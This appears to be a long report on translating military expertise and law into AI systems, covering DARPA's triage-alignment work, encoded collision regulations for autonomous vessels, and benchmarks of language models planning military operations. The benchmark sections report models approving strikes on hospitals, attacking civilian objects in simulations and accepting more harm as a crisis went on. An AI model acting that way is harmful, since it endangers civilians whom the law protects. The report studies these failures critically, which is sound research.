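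Mistakes can also reveal skills that experienced officers might never think to mention. In a study of tank platoon leaders, an officer cadet set up a poor observation position because he could not sense what the other tank officers and the enemy could see. The method depends on memory, though, and people remember vivid incidents best. Klein and MacGregor also warn that "why" questions can lead people to invent reasons, so it is safer to ask a guard what he saw.

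### Recognising a situation

In Klein's earlier studies, experienced fire commanders rarely reported considering more than one option. His recognition-primed decision model explains how they could still act well. A commander recognises a situation as typical, and from this he knows what he can achieve, what to watch for, what will probably happen next and what people usually do. In the simplest cases he takes the usual action at once. With more time, he first imagines carrying it out. If he sees that it will fail, he changes it or moves on to the next most typical option. One commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass rejected a harness and then another standard piece of equipment before settling on a ladder belt, without ever comparing the three side by side.

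A screen that asks the guard to rate four responses on five criteria would therefore not suit the way he decides, and he would not have time to use it. Klein and MacGregor cite studies in which such analytical methods were ineffective when people had less than a minute to respond. A short alert that contradicts his first impression, such as "this van is on today's delivery list", would probably be more useful. But people who decide in the way the model describes do not necessarily decide well.

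After two disasters, the United States Navy took a similar approach to judging whether approaching aircraft are hostile. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, recount that the commander of the USS *Stark* judged an aircraft harmless and 27 of the crew died, while the commander of the USS *Vincennes* judged an airliner hostile and shot it down. An officer with complete data would use about twelve variables to make this judgement, many of which have overlapping ranges. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. A low-flying aircraft may slow down to improve its aim or for an innocent reason.

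Two or three variables are therefore not enough. Hutchins and colleagues stress how the readings change over time and how the aircraft responds to warnings. They describe two ways people make sense of such evidence. In feature matching, an officer compares the situation with earlier ones. In story generation, he looks for an explanation that fits facts which seem to conflict. A guard uses story generation if he decides that a driver is speeding because the lorry behind is too close. A rule such as "above 50 km/h is hostile" uses one feature and ignores possible explanations for the speed.

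### Learning from judgements, actions and comparisons

Engineers can also work from what experts do, without asking for an explanation. Klein and MacGregor describe the lens model, in which experts judge many cases and a statistical formula estimates how much weight they give to each cue. Suppose guards rate 200 simulated approaches for suspicion from 0 to 100, and the best fit is:

```
suspicion = 10 + 30 (if the car ignored the stop sign)
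               + 1 for each km/h above 30
               − 25 (if the car is on the delivery list)
```

A car that passes the sign at 50 km/h scores 60, or 35 if it is on the list. The formula may predict the guards' ratings well even if the guards think in a completely different way. It predicts only their suspicion, so if they trust every listed van, it will subtract the same 25 points for a stolen one.

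In learning from demonstrations, software trains on records of real work and learns to predict what the guard did in each situation. This can capture skills he cannot describe, but the records have to include whatever he relied on. If he let a car through because he knew the driver's voice and the system has only video, the software learns that cars like that one are safe. Small mistakes can also lead the software into situations that no guard demonstrated. If it warns a driver too late, the car is closer than it would have been with a guard on duty, and the records contain few examples of what to do next. Engineers can reduce this problem by running the software in a simulator and asking guards what they would do in the situations it gets into.

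Another approach is to show experts two options and ask which is better. A common method gives options A and B the scores a and b, and adjusts the scores until they fit the experts' choices:

```
probability that an expert prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))
```

If guards prefer a flare to a warning shot 73 per cent of the time, the flare's score is 1 point higher. If its score were 2 points higher, they would prefer it 88 per cent of the time. Comparing two options is usually easier than scoring each one, but the 73 per cent could mean that every guard wavers or that 73 out of 100 always choose the flare and the others never do. Each comparison also has a winner, even if both options are unlawful.

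| Method | What it could capture at the gate | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive task analysis | Guards check the delivery list before a car reaches the barrier | How they tell a confused driver from an attacker |
| Critical decision method | A van full of explosives sits low on its springs | Ordinary approaches that nobody remembers |
| Lens model | How much an ignored sign raises suspicion | Cues missing from the simulation, such as engine noise |
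| Demonstrations | When guards really raise the alarm | Why they did nothing |
| Comparisons | Guards prefer a flare when children are nearby | Whether they should use either option |

### In the Moment

The most direct attempt to make military software decide like particular experts is In the Moment, a programme launched in 2022 by DARPA, the American defence research agency. It began with medical triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first when they cannot treat everyone at once. DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people and an algorithm the same difficult scenarios, then see where the algorithm's answers fell within the range of human ones. Turek (2024), who works at DARPA, writes in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the aim was a numerical alignment score based on the attributes that guide people's decisions. Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate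 difficult decisions to the system.

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) published an early dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They used earlier research and cognitive task analysis interviews with triage experts to choose six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. A medic high in continuing care tends to stay with the current patient, and one high in moral desert favours patients who behaved well. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios whose possible answers showed a high or low level of an attribute. Whoever wrote a scenario labelled its answers, and at least one other researcher checked them.

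Hu and colleagues aligned a language model by describing an attribute in its instructions and by having it vote on answers. To make the model act like a very fair medic, they had it answer five times when told to be high in fairness and five times when told to be low. Each answer's score was its number of high-fairness votes minus its number of low-fairness votes, so an answer with four of the former and one of the latter scored 3.

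The best model, Llama 2 13B, matched the high-level answers 49.4 per cent of the time and the low-level ones 50.6 per cent of the time before alignment. With instructions and voting, the figures rose to 83.0 and 86.4 per cent. Falcon 7B reached only 46.5 and 48.9 per cent even after alignment. These are small models from 2023, and current ones may do much better. The researchers supplied the correct answers themselves, so the scores measure how well a model can act out "high fairness", not how closely it matches any real medic.

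Real medics are seldom simply high or low in an attribute. Adams and Basharat (2025), of the contractor Kitware, say that earlier prompting methods could not align a model finely enough and suffered from its built-in biases. They instead use regression to predict how strongly each option expresses an attribute, so that the software can choose the option closest to a target. If a medic's target for moral desert is 0.3, the software would choose an option scored 0.2 over one scored 0.9. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) develops tests for this kind of alignment that give every answer a value for each attribute, so that researchers can try different trade-offs.

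*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results from 64 military medical personnel. Most were probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The team measured four attributes: favouring patients who were not to blame for the situation, favouring one's own unit, protecting oneself, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. Each participant then saw decisions from three AIs and rated their trust in each. One AI was set close to the participant's own profile, one was a baseline, and one was set far from the profile.

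Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the relationship was weak. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.23, so alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. In a forced choice, participants willing to delegate picked the aligned AI over the baseline 85 per cent of the time. McVay and colleagues also found that the attribute tests predicted some of what participants did in virtual reality, including the order in which they treated patients. These results don't show that more patients would survive, since a medic may trust a system because it makes the same mistakes he does.

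British medics took part in a related trial in October 2025, described in the British government news story *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026). They answered scenarios at a desk and in virtual reality, then reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" and said whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The story gives no results. DARPA (2023) had planned for the second phase of its programme to cover mass casualties, but according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), that phase deals with cybersecurity.

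### Getting people to state their values

Researchers at TNO, the Dutch research organisation where Heijnen and colleagues work, have studied how to draw out goals and values as well as skills. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* describes a moral model as a specification of values that a machine can interpret. Heijnen and colleagues point out that people struggle to supply one, because their first sense of right and wrong is often emotional and depends on their role and the situation. They suggest scenarios, short written cases and virtual reality to help people reflect.

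Asking a guard at the gate "how much do you value bystanders?" would give an engineer little to use. A simulation could show him the same speeding car with nobody nearby, then with a colleague beside the road, then with a family. If he fires in the first two cases but not the third, the interviewer can ask whether he would still hold fire if 30 people were behind the gate. His answers would reveal some of his priorities, though people may act differently when the danger is real.

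Heijnen and colleagues also say that developers should not decide for themselves how a moral value affects the system's behaviour. Yet in one of their example development methods, engineers assemble images of representative "hostile vehicles", which could leave the engineers to decide what counts as hostile. The chapter reports no trial of the process it proposes.

### When experts disagree

Developers who align software to an expert still have to choose which expert. DARPA (2025) says of In the Moment that "we need to understand what to align to". Phillips, Tanaka and Woods propose comparing an AI's triage decisions with a human consensus, but note that experts may disagree about whether a best set of decisions exists. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly says that there may be no single set of preferences that suits everyone.

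When experts disagree, engineers should first find out whether they differ about the facts or about what matters, as with disagreements over civilian casualties. A clearer video may settle an argument about a van's suspension, but not one about how much risk to bystanders is acceptable. If the experts differ about what matters, someone with authority has to choose a policy, or the software can show the guard that experienced colleagues disagreed.

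Klein and MacGregor found that professionals may be unwilling to contradict one another, so it also helps to interview experts separately. They add that senior experts are often too busy to take part, quiet ones may decline, and rank is an unreliable guide to skill. Instead of relying on rank, a team could test candidates on recordings of approaches whose outcomes it knows, and give more weight to those who judge them accurately.

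### Expertise from an earlier war

A guard may have learned his job where attackers used heavily loaded lorries. If they now use motorcycles, his skill at spotting sagging springs is of little use, and software trained on his judgements will have the same weakness. An enemy can also exploit experience. Klein and MacGregor describe how a commander could be fooled by activity that resembles what the enemy did before an earlier operation, and ignore what else it might mean.

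Hutchins and colleagues thought that Navy systems well suited to all-out war might work less well near coasts, where friendly, hostile and neutral craft share a small space. Engineers can record when and where each piece of expertise comes from, and test the software separately on recent cases. If it catches 90 per cent of attacks in five-year-old records but only 50 per cent in this year's, an overall average will hide the drop. Interviewers can also ask what an attacker would do if he knew which cues the guards relied on.

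### The manual and the practice

When an interviewer asks operators what they do, they sometimes describe what the manual says. That answer is safe if a superior may read the transcript, and on Dreyfus's account the manual's rules may be the only ones they can remember. Sailors asked about good seamanship may likewise recite the collision regulations. A question about a specific case, such as a van the operator saw last Tuesday, is harder to answer from the manual than a question about vans in general.

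Engineers can also compare what people say with what they do. Suppose guards say they always give three warnings, but recordings show that they usually give only one when a car approaches fast. They may have learned that the car will reach them before they can give a second, in which case the manual needs changing, or they may be skipping warnings they had time to give. An engineer cannot tell which from the count alone, so a guard and a military lawyer should review the recordings together. Promising not to punish anyone for what the interviews reveal would encourage honesty, but an armed force cannot properly make that promise about a possible war crime.

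### Copying unlawful habits

Imitating experts is most dangerous when their habits break the law. In the Moment measures how far medics favour their own unit and patients who are not to blame. But Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which *Battlefield Triage A Resolvable Moral Tragedy* quotes, allows "only urgent medical reasons" to determine the order of treatment. The paper also gives the opposing argument that soldiers owe special loyalty to their comrades. Even a medic who accepts that argument must not treat a comrade's broken finger before an enemy's severed artery.

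*ALIGN* (2025) includes an example with a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The baseline AI treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious, while the AI aligned to moral desert treats the other patient first. If both were soldiers wounded in a war, the aligned AI would break the rule that only medical urgency decides who is treated first. In the British trial, the question about favouring people from a similar military background assumed comparable injuries, so the preference could only break a tie.

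Engineers can deal with unlawful preferences by having the software apply the law before anyone's preferences. The software would first rank patients by medical urgency and use the medic's profile only to choose between equally urgent patients. Military lawyers would decide which preferences may break a tie. Measuring unlawful preferences is still worthwhile because it shows an armed force which medics need more training.

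At the gate, guards may have raised the alarm more often when the driver was a young man, and software trained on their actions will probably do the same. Removing age and sex from the data probably wouldn't fix this, so the team should compare alarm rates for drivers who approached at the same speed and responded to warnings in the same way. If young men still set off the alarm twice as often, the team should look for a lawful reason and retrain the software if it finds none. The team should keep records of unlawful shootings in the data, labelled as mistakes, because deleting them would leave the software with fewer examples of when to hold fire.

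## How well have the rules for avoiding collisions at sea been encoded?

The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, here called the collision regulations, bind warships as well as merchant ships. The American statute that applies them, reprinted in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, covers "all vessels, public and private" on the high seas. Engineers have worked for many years on encoding these rules, so they are a useful test of how far law and expertise can be translated into rules for military AI systems.

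Some of the rules are exact. A vessel is overtaking another if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side. Others are as open to interpretation as anything in Additional Protocol I. Rule 8 requires action "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and Rule 16 requires "early and substantial action". Rule 2 makes sailors' know-how part of the law, because a crew is also at fault if it neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". It also allows a vessel to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

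Human crews often fail to follow the rules for avoiding collisions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the regulations were the largest contributing factor.

### Classifying an encounter

The software starts with each vessel's position, course and speed. It assumes that neither will change course or speed, and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will then be:

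```
time to closest approach = −(p · v) / (v · v)
distance at that time    = |p + v × time|
```

Here p is the other vessel's position relative to one's own, and v is its relative velocity. The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. If the other vessel is 6 nautical miles ahead and half a mile to one side, on the opposite course, and both are doing 15 knots, then p is (0.5, 6) and v is (0, −30). The vessels will be closest in 180/900 of an hour, or 12 minutes, when they are half a mile apart.

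*VORRT-COLREGs* (2021), a typical path planner, assumes a risk of collision if that distance is below a set minimum. This meeting is a risk if the minimum is one mile, but not if it is 0.3 miles. Under Rule 7, however, risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, and may exist even if it does, particularly near a very large vessel or a tow. A program that treats a tug as a single point might plan to pass 300 metres behind it, straight across a 500-metre towline.

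The software then has to decide which rule applies. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, use two angles, each measured from one vessel's bow to the other vessel. If both are under 13 degrees, the meeting is head-on and both vessels must turn to starboard (right). The treaty's 22.5 degrees identifies overtaking, where the overtaking vessel must keep clear. Most other meetings with a risk of collision are crossings, where the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must give way while the other stands on, keeping its course and speed.

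The figure of 13 degrees is a default setting, and the treaty refers only to "nearly reciprocal courses". Suppose two equally fast vessels are on a collision course and each sees the other 10 degrees off its bow. An examiner who uses 13 degrees would treat the meeting as head-on and fail the vessel with the other to port (left) if it held its course, while one who uses 5 degrees would treat it as a crossing and fail the same vessel for turning. Under Rule 14, a vessel in any doubt must assume that the meeting is head-on, much as an attacker in doubt must presume under Article 50 that a person is a civilian. But a program that compares an angle of 13.1 degrees with a limit of 13 will treat the meeting as a crossing unless someone sets a margin of error that counts as doubt.

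### Twelve minutes

Suppose the two vessels are exactly head-on, 6 miles apart and closing at 30 knots. If one vessel turns by an angle θ when they are R apart, they will pass R × sin(θ/2) apart. If both turn by θ, they will pass R × sin θ apart. The table ignores the time a ship takes to turn, which would reduce the passing distance for late turns.

| Time left when the vessel acts | Distance apart (miles) | Passing distance if one turns 30° (miles) | Passing distance if both turn 30° (miles) | Turn one vessel needs to pass a mile off |
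|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 19° |
| 8 minutes | 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 29° |
| 6 minutes | 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 39° |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 60° |
| 2 minutes | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No practical turn |

If a program defines "ample time" as eight minutes, a 30-degree turn lets its vessel pass a mile from the other even if the other does nothing. If it defines the phrase as four minutes, the same turn achieves that distance only if the other vessel also obeys Rule 14. Choosing the number therefore requires a judgement about how far to rely on other vessels to follow the rules.

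*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) writes the duty to give way in temporal logic, which adds time limits to ordinary logic. Once an encounter has lasted long enough for the duty to apply, the vessel must manoeuvre within a fixed time and be off the collision course within twice that time. These limits make the duty checkable, but a loaded tanker and a patrol boat need very different amounts of time to manoeuvre.

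### Rules, optimisation and learning

A rule-based controller classifies the encounter and makes the matching manoeuvre, so an inspector can trace each turn to a rule. Its designers have to supply most of the numbers, which *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) describes as a challenge because the rules were written for people and contain few figures. The controller must also store its first classification of the encounter, because Rule 13 requires an overtaking vessel to keep clear until it is past, even if the angle between the two vessels changes to that of a crossing. Software that reclassifies the encounter every second could switch the duty to give way to the other vessel halfway through.

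An optimiser scores many possible courses and speeds and picks the best, which allows a vessel to balance several goals at once. *COLREGS-Compliant Autonomous Collision Avoidance Using Multi-Objective Optimization with Interval Programming* (Woerner, 2014) took this approach. But an optimiser that must pass a mile off and is otherwise weighted towards staying on course will turn only 19 degrees at a distance of 6 miles. That is enough to avoid a collision, but Rule 8 also requires a turn large enough to be "readily apparent" to the other vessel. According to Woerner and colleagues, case law sets the minimum at 35 degrees and common practice accepts 30. They warn that poorly chosen weights can easily produce turns that are too small.

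Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding good results. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports correct behaviour in all 100 runs of each of three simple encounters, but warns that this might not carry over to complex ones. Even for the simple encounters, 100 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent.

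*COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that its software crossed ahead of the other vessel, though with a good margin, when that vessel approached from more than 45 degrees off the bow. The paper calls this intuitive because it avoids a sharp turn, and notes that "keep well clear" is ambiguous. But Rule 15 also requires a power-driven vessel that must give way to avoid crossing ahead if circumstances allow, so a court might well hold the software's route against the vessel's owner.

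These studies are mostly small and use different simulators, so they cannot show which method is best. They also share a difficulty, interpreting the regulations and turning them into algorithms, which reviews cited in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) still list among the field's challenges.

### How examiners score compliance

Papers used to claim that a vessel complied with the regulations without saying which rules they meant or how they had measured it. Woerner and colleagues proposed scoring each encounter from the vessels' recorded tracks. One score, for safety, depends on how close the vessels came and which way they were pointing. Passing ahead of another vessel is more dangerous than passing the same distance behind it. A separate score for compliance starts at 100 per cent and falls with each fault. For late action the deduction is:

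```
maximum deduction × (distance at detection − distance at manoeuvre)
                  / distance at detection
```

Suppose the maximum deduction is 40 per cent. A vessel that detects another at 6 miles and turns at 3 miles loses 20 per cent. If better radar had detected the other vessel at 12 miles, it would lose 30 per cent for the same turn. The law treats "feasible" similarly, requiring more of a unit that can see more. But the formula also penalises an officer who watches a distant ship for ten minutes before deciding he needs to turn.

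Under the default settings, a vessel that must give way can lose up to 50 per cent for an inconspicuous turn. The penalty shrinks steadily to zero at 30 degrees, but the scoring program does not apply it when it is below 30 per cent. A turn of 13 degrees therefore receives no penalty, although the same paper cites 30 to 35 degrees as the minimum. Evaluators can fix this by changing the defaults, but only if they notice the problem.

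They also choose how to combine scores. If a vessel gets 90 per cent for distance and 20 per cent for its angle, averaging the two with equal weights gives 55 per cent, while multiplying them gives 18 per cent. Woerner and colleagues leave the pass mark to whoever certifies the vessel.

One set of algorithms for scoring compliance covers Rules 13 to 17, for power-driven vessels in sight of one another. The algorithms assume that the examiner knows where every vessel is, so a good score doesn't show that the vessel would have detected the others itself. *Methods for Testing COLREGS Compliance in Autonomous Surface Vehicles* draws its test cases from past collisions, other incidents and expert knowledge, which should make them harder than encounters an engineer might invent. Simulators can supply many more cases, but *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023)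 points out that testing on that scale requires automatic scoring.

### Sea Hunter and the code for autonomous ships

Some of this software has been tested on the water. Woerner's doctoral thesis, *Multi-contact protocol-constrained collision avoidance for autonomous marine vehicles*, reports tests of ten complex scenarios with up to five vessels at a time, and over 6,150 encounters between pairs. Five vessels make ten pairs, so these could come from as few as 615 separate meetings. Woerner also ran trials with human-driven vessels, which are closer to the traffic an uncrewed vessel will meet in a harbour.

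The best-known naval example is Sea Hunter, a 40-metre trimaran that DARPA christened in 2016. DARPA designed it to operate without a crew, trailing submarines while obeying the collision regulations. It later sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with hardly anyone aboard. In 2023 the United States Navy sent it and three other uncrewed vessels to the western Pacific, and in 2025 DARPA christened Defiant, a ship designed with no provision for people aboard. The voyages are good evidence of endurance but weaker evidence of compliance with the regulations, since a vessel in mid-ocean may go for days without meeting another on a collision course.

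Civilian regulators agreed on a framework only in May 2026, when the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when working from an office ashore. The code does not govern Sea Hunter because it covers only cargo ships, but the collision regulations do apply to it.

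The code does little to make "ample time" more precise. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), based on a February draft, reports that the code incorporates the collision regulations by reference and mostly sets goals. The draft had no specific standard for understanding sound signals or radio calls, which most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet do. A better reading of the law would not fix this failure of perception. Rule 19, for example, requires a vessel that hears a fog signal ahead to slow down unless it has established that there is no risk of collision, but software that cannot hear the signal will not respond to it.

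### Rule 2 and the third vessel

Other failures come from the law's structure, because the rules for encounters assign duties between two vessels at a time. If vessel B is overtaking vessel A while vessel C crosses from A's starboard side, A must hold its course for B but turn to starboard for C. Rule 2 allows A to break a rule to avoid immediate danger, but it does not specify which rule to break.

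Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, respond by ranking duties only where the law does. Avoiding a collision comes first, and giving way and standing on both come below it, with neither ranked above the other. The software looks for a set of paths in which no vessel could do better by its own ranking if it alone changed its path. A manufacturer or regulator may add further priorities, such as ranking giving way above standing on. Lercher and colleagues prove that such additions can remove solutions from the lawful set but never add unlawful ones, a guarantee that an optimiser with numerical weights does not offer.

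The case study tested the method on seven encounters of two to four vessels. In the chosen solutions, every broken rule either conflicted with a duty of higher or unranked priority or was impossible to satisfy with the available manoeuvres. This is useful for auditing because an investigator can see why a vessel turned. However, the case study assumes good visibility, and the vessels have to exchange proposed paths, which a fishing boat with a human skipper will not do. The number of combinations to check also grows exponentially with the number of vessels.

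The audit measures compliance with the encoded rules, which may differ from the law as courts apply it. Woerner and colleagues report that courts have repeatedly read "keep her course and speed" to allow steady, predictable manoeuvres, including those needed to obey the collision regulations towards another vessel. On that reading, A can turn for C without failing in its duty to B. Some of the conflict arises because the encoded rules follow the treaty's wording but leave out the case law.

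The rest of Rule 2 is harder to encode. By custom, small craft keep out of the way of very large ships even when the rules give the small craft priority. A drone boat that stands on (keeps its course and speed) in front of a container ship may obey Rule 15 but still ignore the ordinary practice of seamen. Engineers can add exceptions for that custom, for a shoal to starboard and for a regatta, but Rule 2 exists to cover dangers nobody has listed. Timing is also a problem. A vessel that is standing on may act once it becomes apparent that the other is not giving way, and must act once the other can no longer avoid the collision alone. Courts have usually put about 25 per cent of the blame on vessels that stood on until they were hit.

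### From ships to weapons

Several of these techniques would be useful in software for the use of force. A military could require suppliers to name the rules their tests cover, instead of claiming general compliance with the law of armed conflict. It could also copy Lercher and colleagues' refusal to invent priorities, so that the software reports a conflict between two duties instead of hiding it in a weighted sum. But their method does not rank collisions with different vessels, because the law favours neither, so it would not choose between hitting a ferry and an empty barge. This limit matters for military software because proportionality requires a commander to make a comparison at least as difficult.

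Engineers encoding the collision rules also have evidence that weapons developers mostly lack. Courts have decided how large a turn must be and who was to blame for a late one, but no comparable line of cases covers how many deaths are excessive. Ships' transponders record huge numbers of ordinary encounters, from which a team can learn when crews in a particular strait usually turn. The team must still check that habit against the law, as the gap between 30 and 35 degrees shows. A near miss at sea reveals a mistake before anyone dies, and both crews can describe it afterwards. But when an airstrike kills a farmer mistaken for a fighter, the mistake may never be recorded.

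The crews of two ships that meet in a strait also share the aim of avoiding a collision. Each ship shows lights so that the other can tell which way it is heading, and either can usually slow down if its officers are unsure. In combat, an enemy wants the software to misread him, and a patrol that holds its fire to wait for better information may be shot at. Naval vessels also lose some of the benefit of cooperation between crews. The IMO is introducing a more secure ship-tracking system, expected from 2028, partly to make false position reports harder. An opponent could still send fishing boats across a drone's bow from starboard, one after another, making it give way so often that it loses the submarine it was following.

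## Can language models work from the text of the law?

Engineers have spent years replacing phrases such as "in ample time" with numbers. A language model seems to make that work unnecessary, because it can take the rule as written as input. A headquarters could describe a proposed strike to a model, supply the text of Article 57 and ask whether the strike is lawful. Or it could ask the model only to translate the article into logic, have people check the translation, and use a separate program to apply it. If the model applies the law directly, a lawyer can inspect only its answer and whatever reasons it writes.

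### Asking a model for a plan

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models stay within the law when they plan an operation. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and replaced the names of countries and places with labels such as "Nation A". The scenarios involve difficulties such as human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. In each one, the model plays one side's commander and drafts a plan.

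Three experts in military law broke the legal principles down into checklists. Three language models then checked each plan against the checklists and decided by majority vote. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that the plans met, and the recognition score is the share that the model mentioned.

| Model | Scenarios refused | Compliance | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
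| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% | 25.4% |

Even 92 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because it is the share of individual constraints that the model respected, and a plan can face several. If a plan faces three constraints and the model respects each one 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 78 per cent of its plans will respect all three.

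How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to how well it complied with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 and broke the law more often when it did answer. The three commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the post-Soviet region, although Li and colleagues considered the two groups equally violent. The scenarios named no countries, so the models either recognised the conflict or reacted to some other detail. Buyers can therefore learn little about whether a model knows the law from seeing it decline military questions.

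A unit with an unreliable connection may have to run a small model on a laptop. In the test, small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Engineers also compress models to save memory, for example by storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of 16. Compression cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, so a military that plans to field a compressed model has to test that version.

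Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mostly because they fail to recognize that it applies. Compliance and recognition rise together in the table, but stronger models might be better at both. It would be more convincing to compare how often a single model complied with the constraints it recognized and with those it missed.

### Who decided what was lawful?

Disproportionate force was the largest category, at 38 per cent of the violations. To score it, the experts had reduced proportionality to a checklist based on earlier cases. De Wijze and colleagues found that academics and officers disagreed widely about how much civilian harm is acceptable, so three other experts might have written a checklist that passed some of the plans this one failed. A score of 92 per cent measures agreement with these three experts' reading of the law. The choice of experts matters less for a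 strike on a working hospital, which hardly any lawyer would defend.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the plans and were also among the models tested. Claude and GPT took the top two places, and DeepSeek came first among the models with openly available weights. They may just be the strongest models, but as judges they may also have favoured plans like their own.

Li and colleagues tested five language models as possible judges by comparing their verdicts with those of human experts on 27 scenarios. When the models used the checklists, they agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average and wrongly judged 6.2 per cent of the lawful plans to be unlawful. When they used their own legal judgement, those figures were 71.1 and 20.0 per cent. A majority of three judges may do better than one, but errors of this size make the gap between Claude and GPT hard to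 interpret.

The fall to 71.1 per cent is also some of the most direct evidence on whether models can work from general legal principles. The models were much closer to the experts when the experts had already translated the law into specific questions, though the sample is small.

### A conflict that lasts several turns

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested how models behave as a conflict continues, which a single plan doesn't show. It ran 90 simulations in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose targets over several turns. All three breached the principle of distinction by attacking civilian objects, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5, so the level of legal risk depended on which model was used.

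The models also accepted more harm as the crisis went on. The average casualty value of their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These simulated values show a trend but do not predict how many people would die in a real war. Testers who looked only at the first turns would have overestimated the models' restraint.

The study does not claim to compare the models with objectively correct decisions. It counts attacks on civilian objects separately from attacks on dual-use objects, such as a power station that serves both a city and a military base. The legality of attacking a dual-use object depends more on the circumstances. The study tested older models than *WARBENCH* did, and developers have since released newer models than those in either study. The two tests differ too much for the better scores in *WARBENCH* to be a measure of progress.

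### Models that have studied the manuals

Some suppliers have adapted general models for military work. Scale AI, an American data company, made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 (training it further) on material that the company says included military doctrine and the law of armed conflict. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists its uses as drafting courses of action, analysing adversaries and strategic planning. The paper also lists Thunderforge, an American project from 2025 in which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building a human-supervised planning system for commands in the Pacific and Europe.

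Contract descriptions like these explain what a system is for, but not how often its plans are lawful. The study doesn't settle this either, because it tested unadapted models and explicitly makes no prediction about military versions. Training on a manual could plausibly help a model identify a dam as specially protected. It could also teach the model one state's reading of "feasible" as if everyone accepted it.

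A civilian experiment suggests that fine-tuning may bring only modest gains. For *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,232 questions about American taxes, housing law, immigration appeals and airline baggage fees, and trained a mid-sized model to translate the relevant rules into programs. Training improved the programs, but the final answers got only a little better. Running Defense Llama and the original Llama 3 on the same military scenarios would show whether Defense Llama's extra training made a difference.

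Engineers can instead let a model search the manual while it works, so when a rule is amended they only need to replace the file. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) gave models a statute as a file, with tools for searching it and doing calculations. On difficult tax questions, GPT-5.2 went from 30 to 60 per cent correct, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34 to 11 per cent. The weaker models used far more text and often reached the same wrong answers. A search tool therefore does not make up for the weakness of the small models that a unit might carry on a laptop.

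### Does the answer stay the same?

A commander could hardly rely on a model that changed its answer about whether the same strike was lawful. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compares two attempts by each model at calculating the tax owed in 100 invented cases. GPT-5 gave the same answer both times in 82 cases, GPT-4.1 in 55 and DeepSeek-V3 in 31. The answers had to match to the dollar, so yes-or-no questions would produce more agreement, some of it by chance. Of GPT-5's 82 consistent answers, 9 were wrong.

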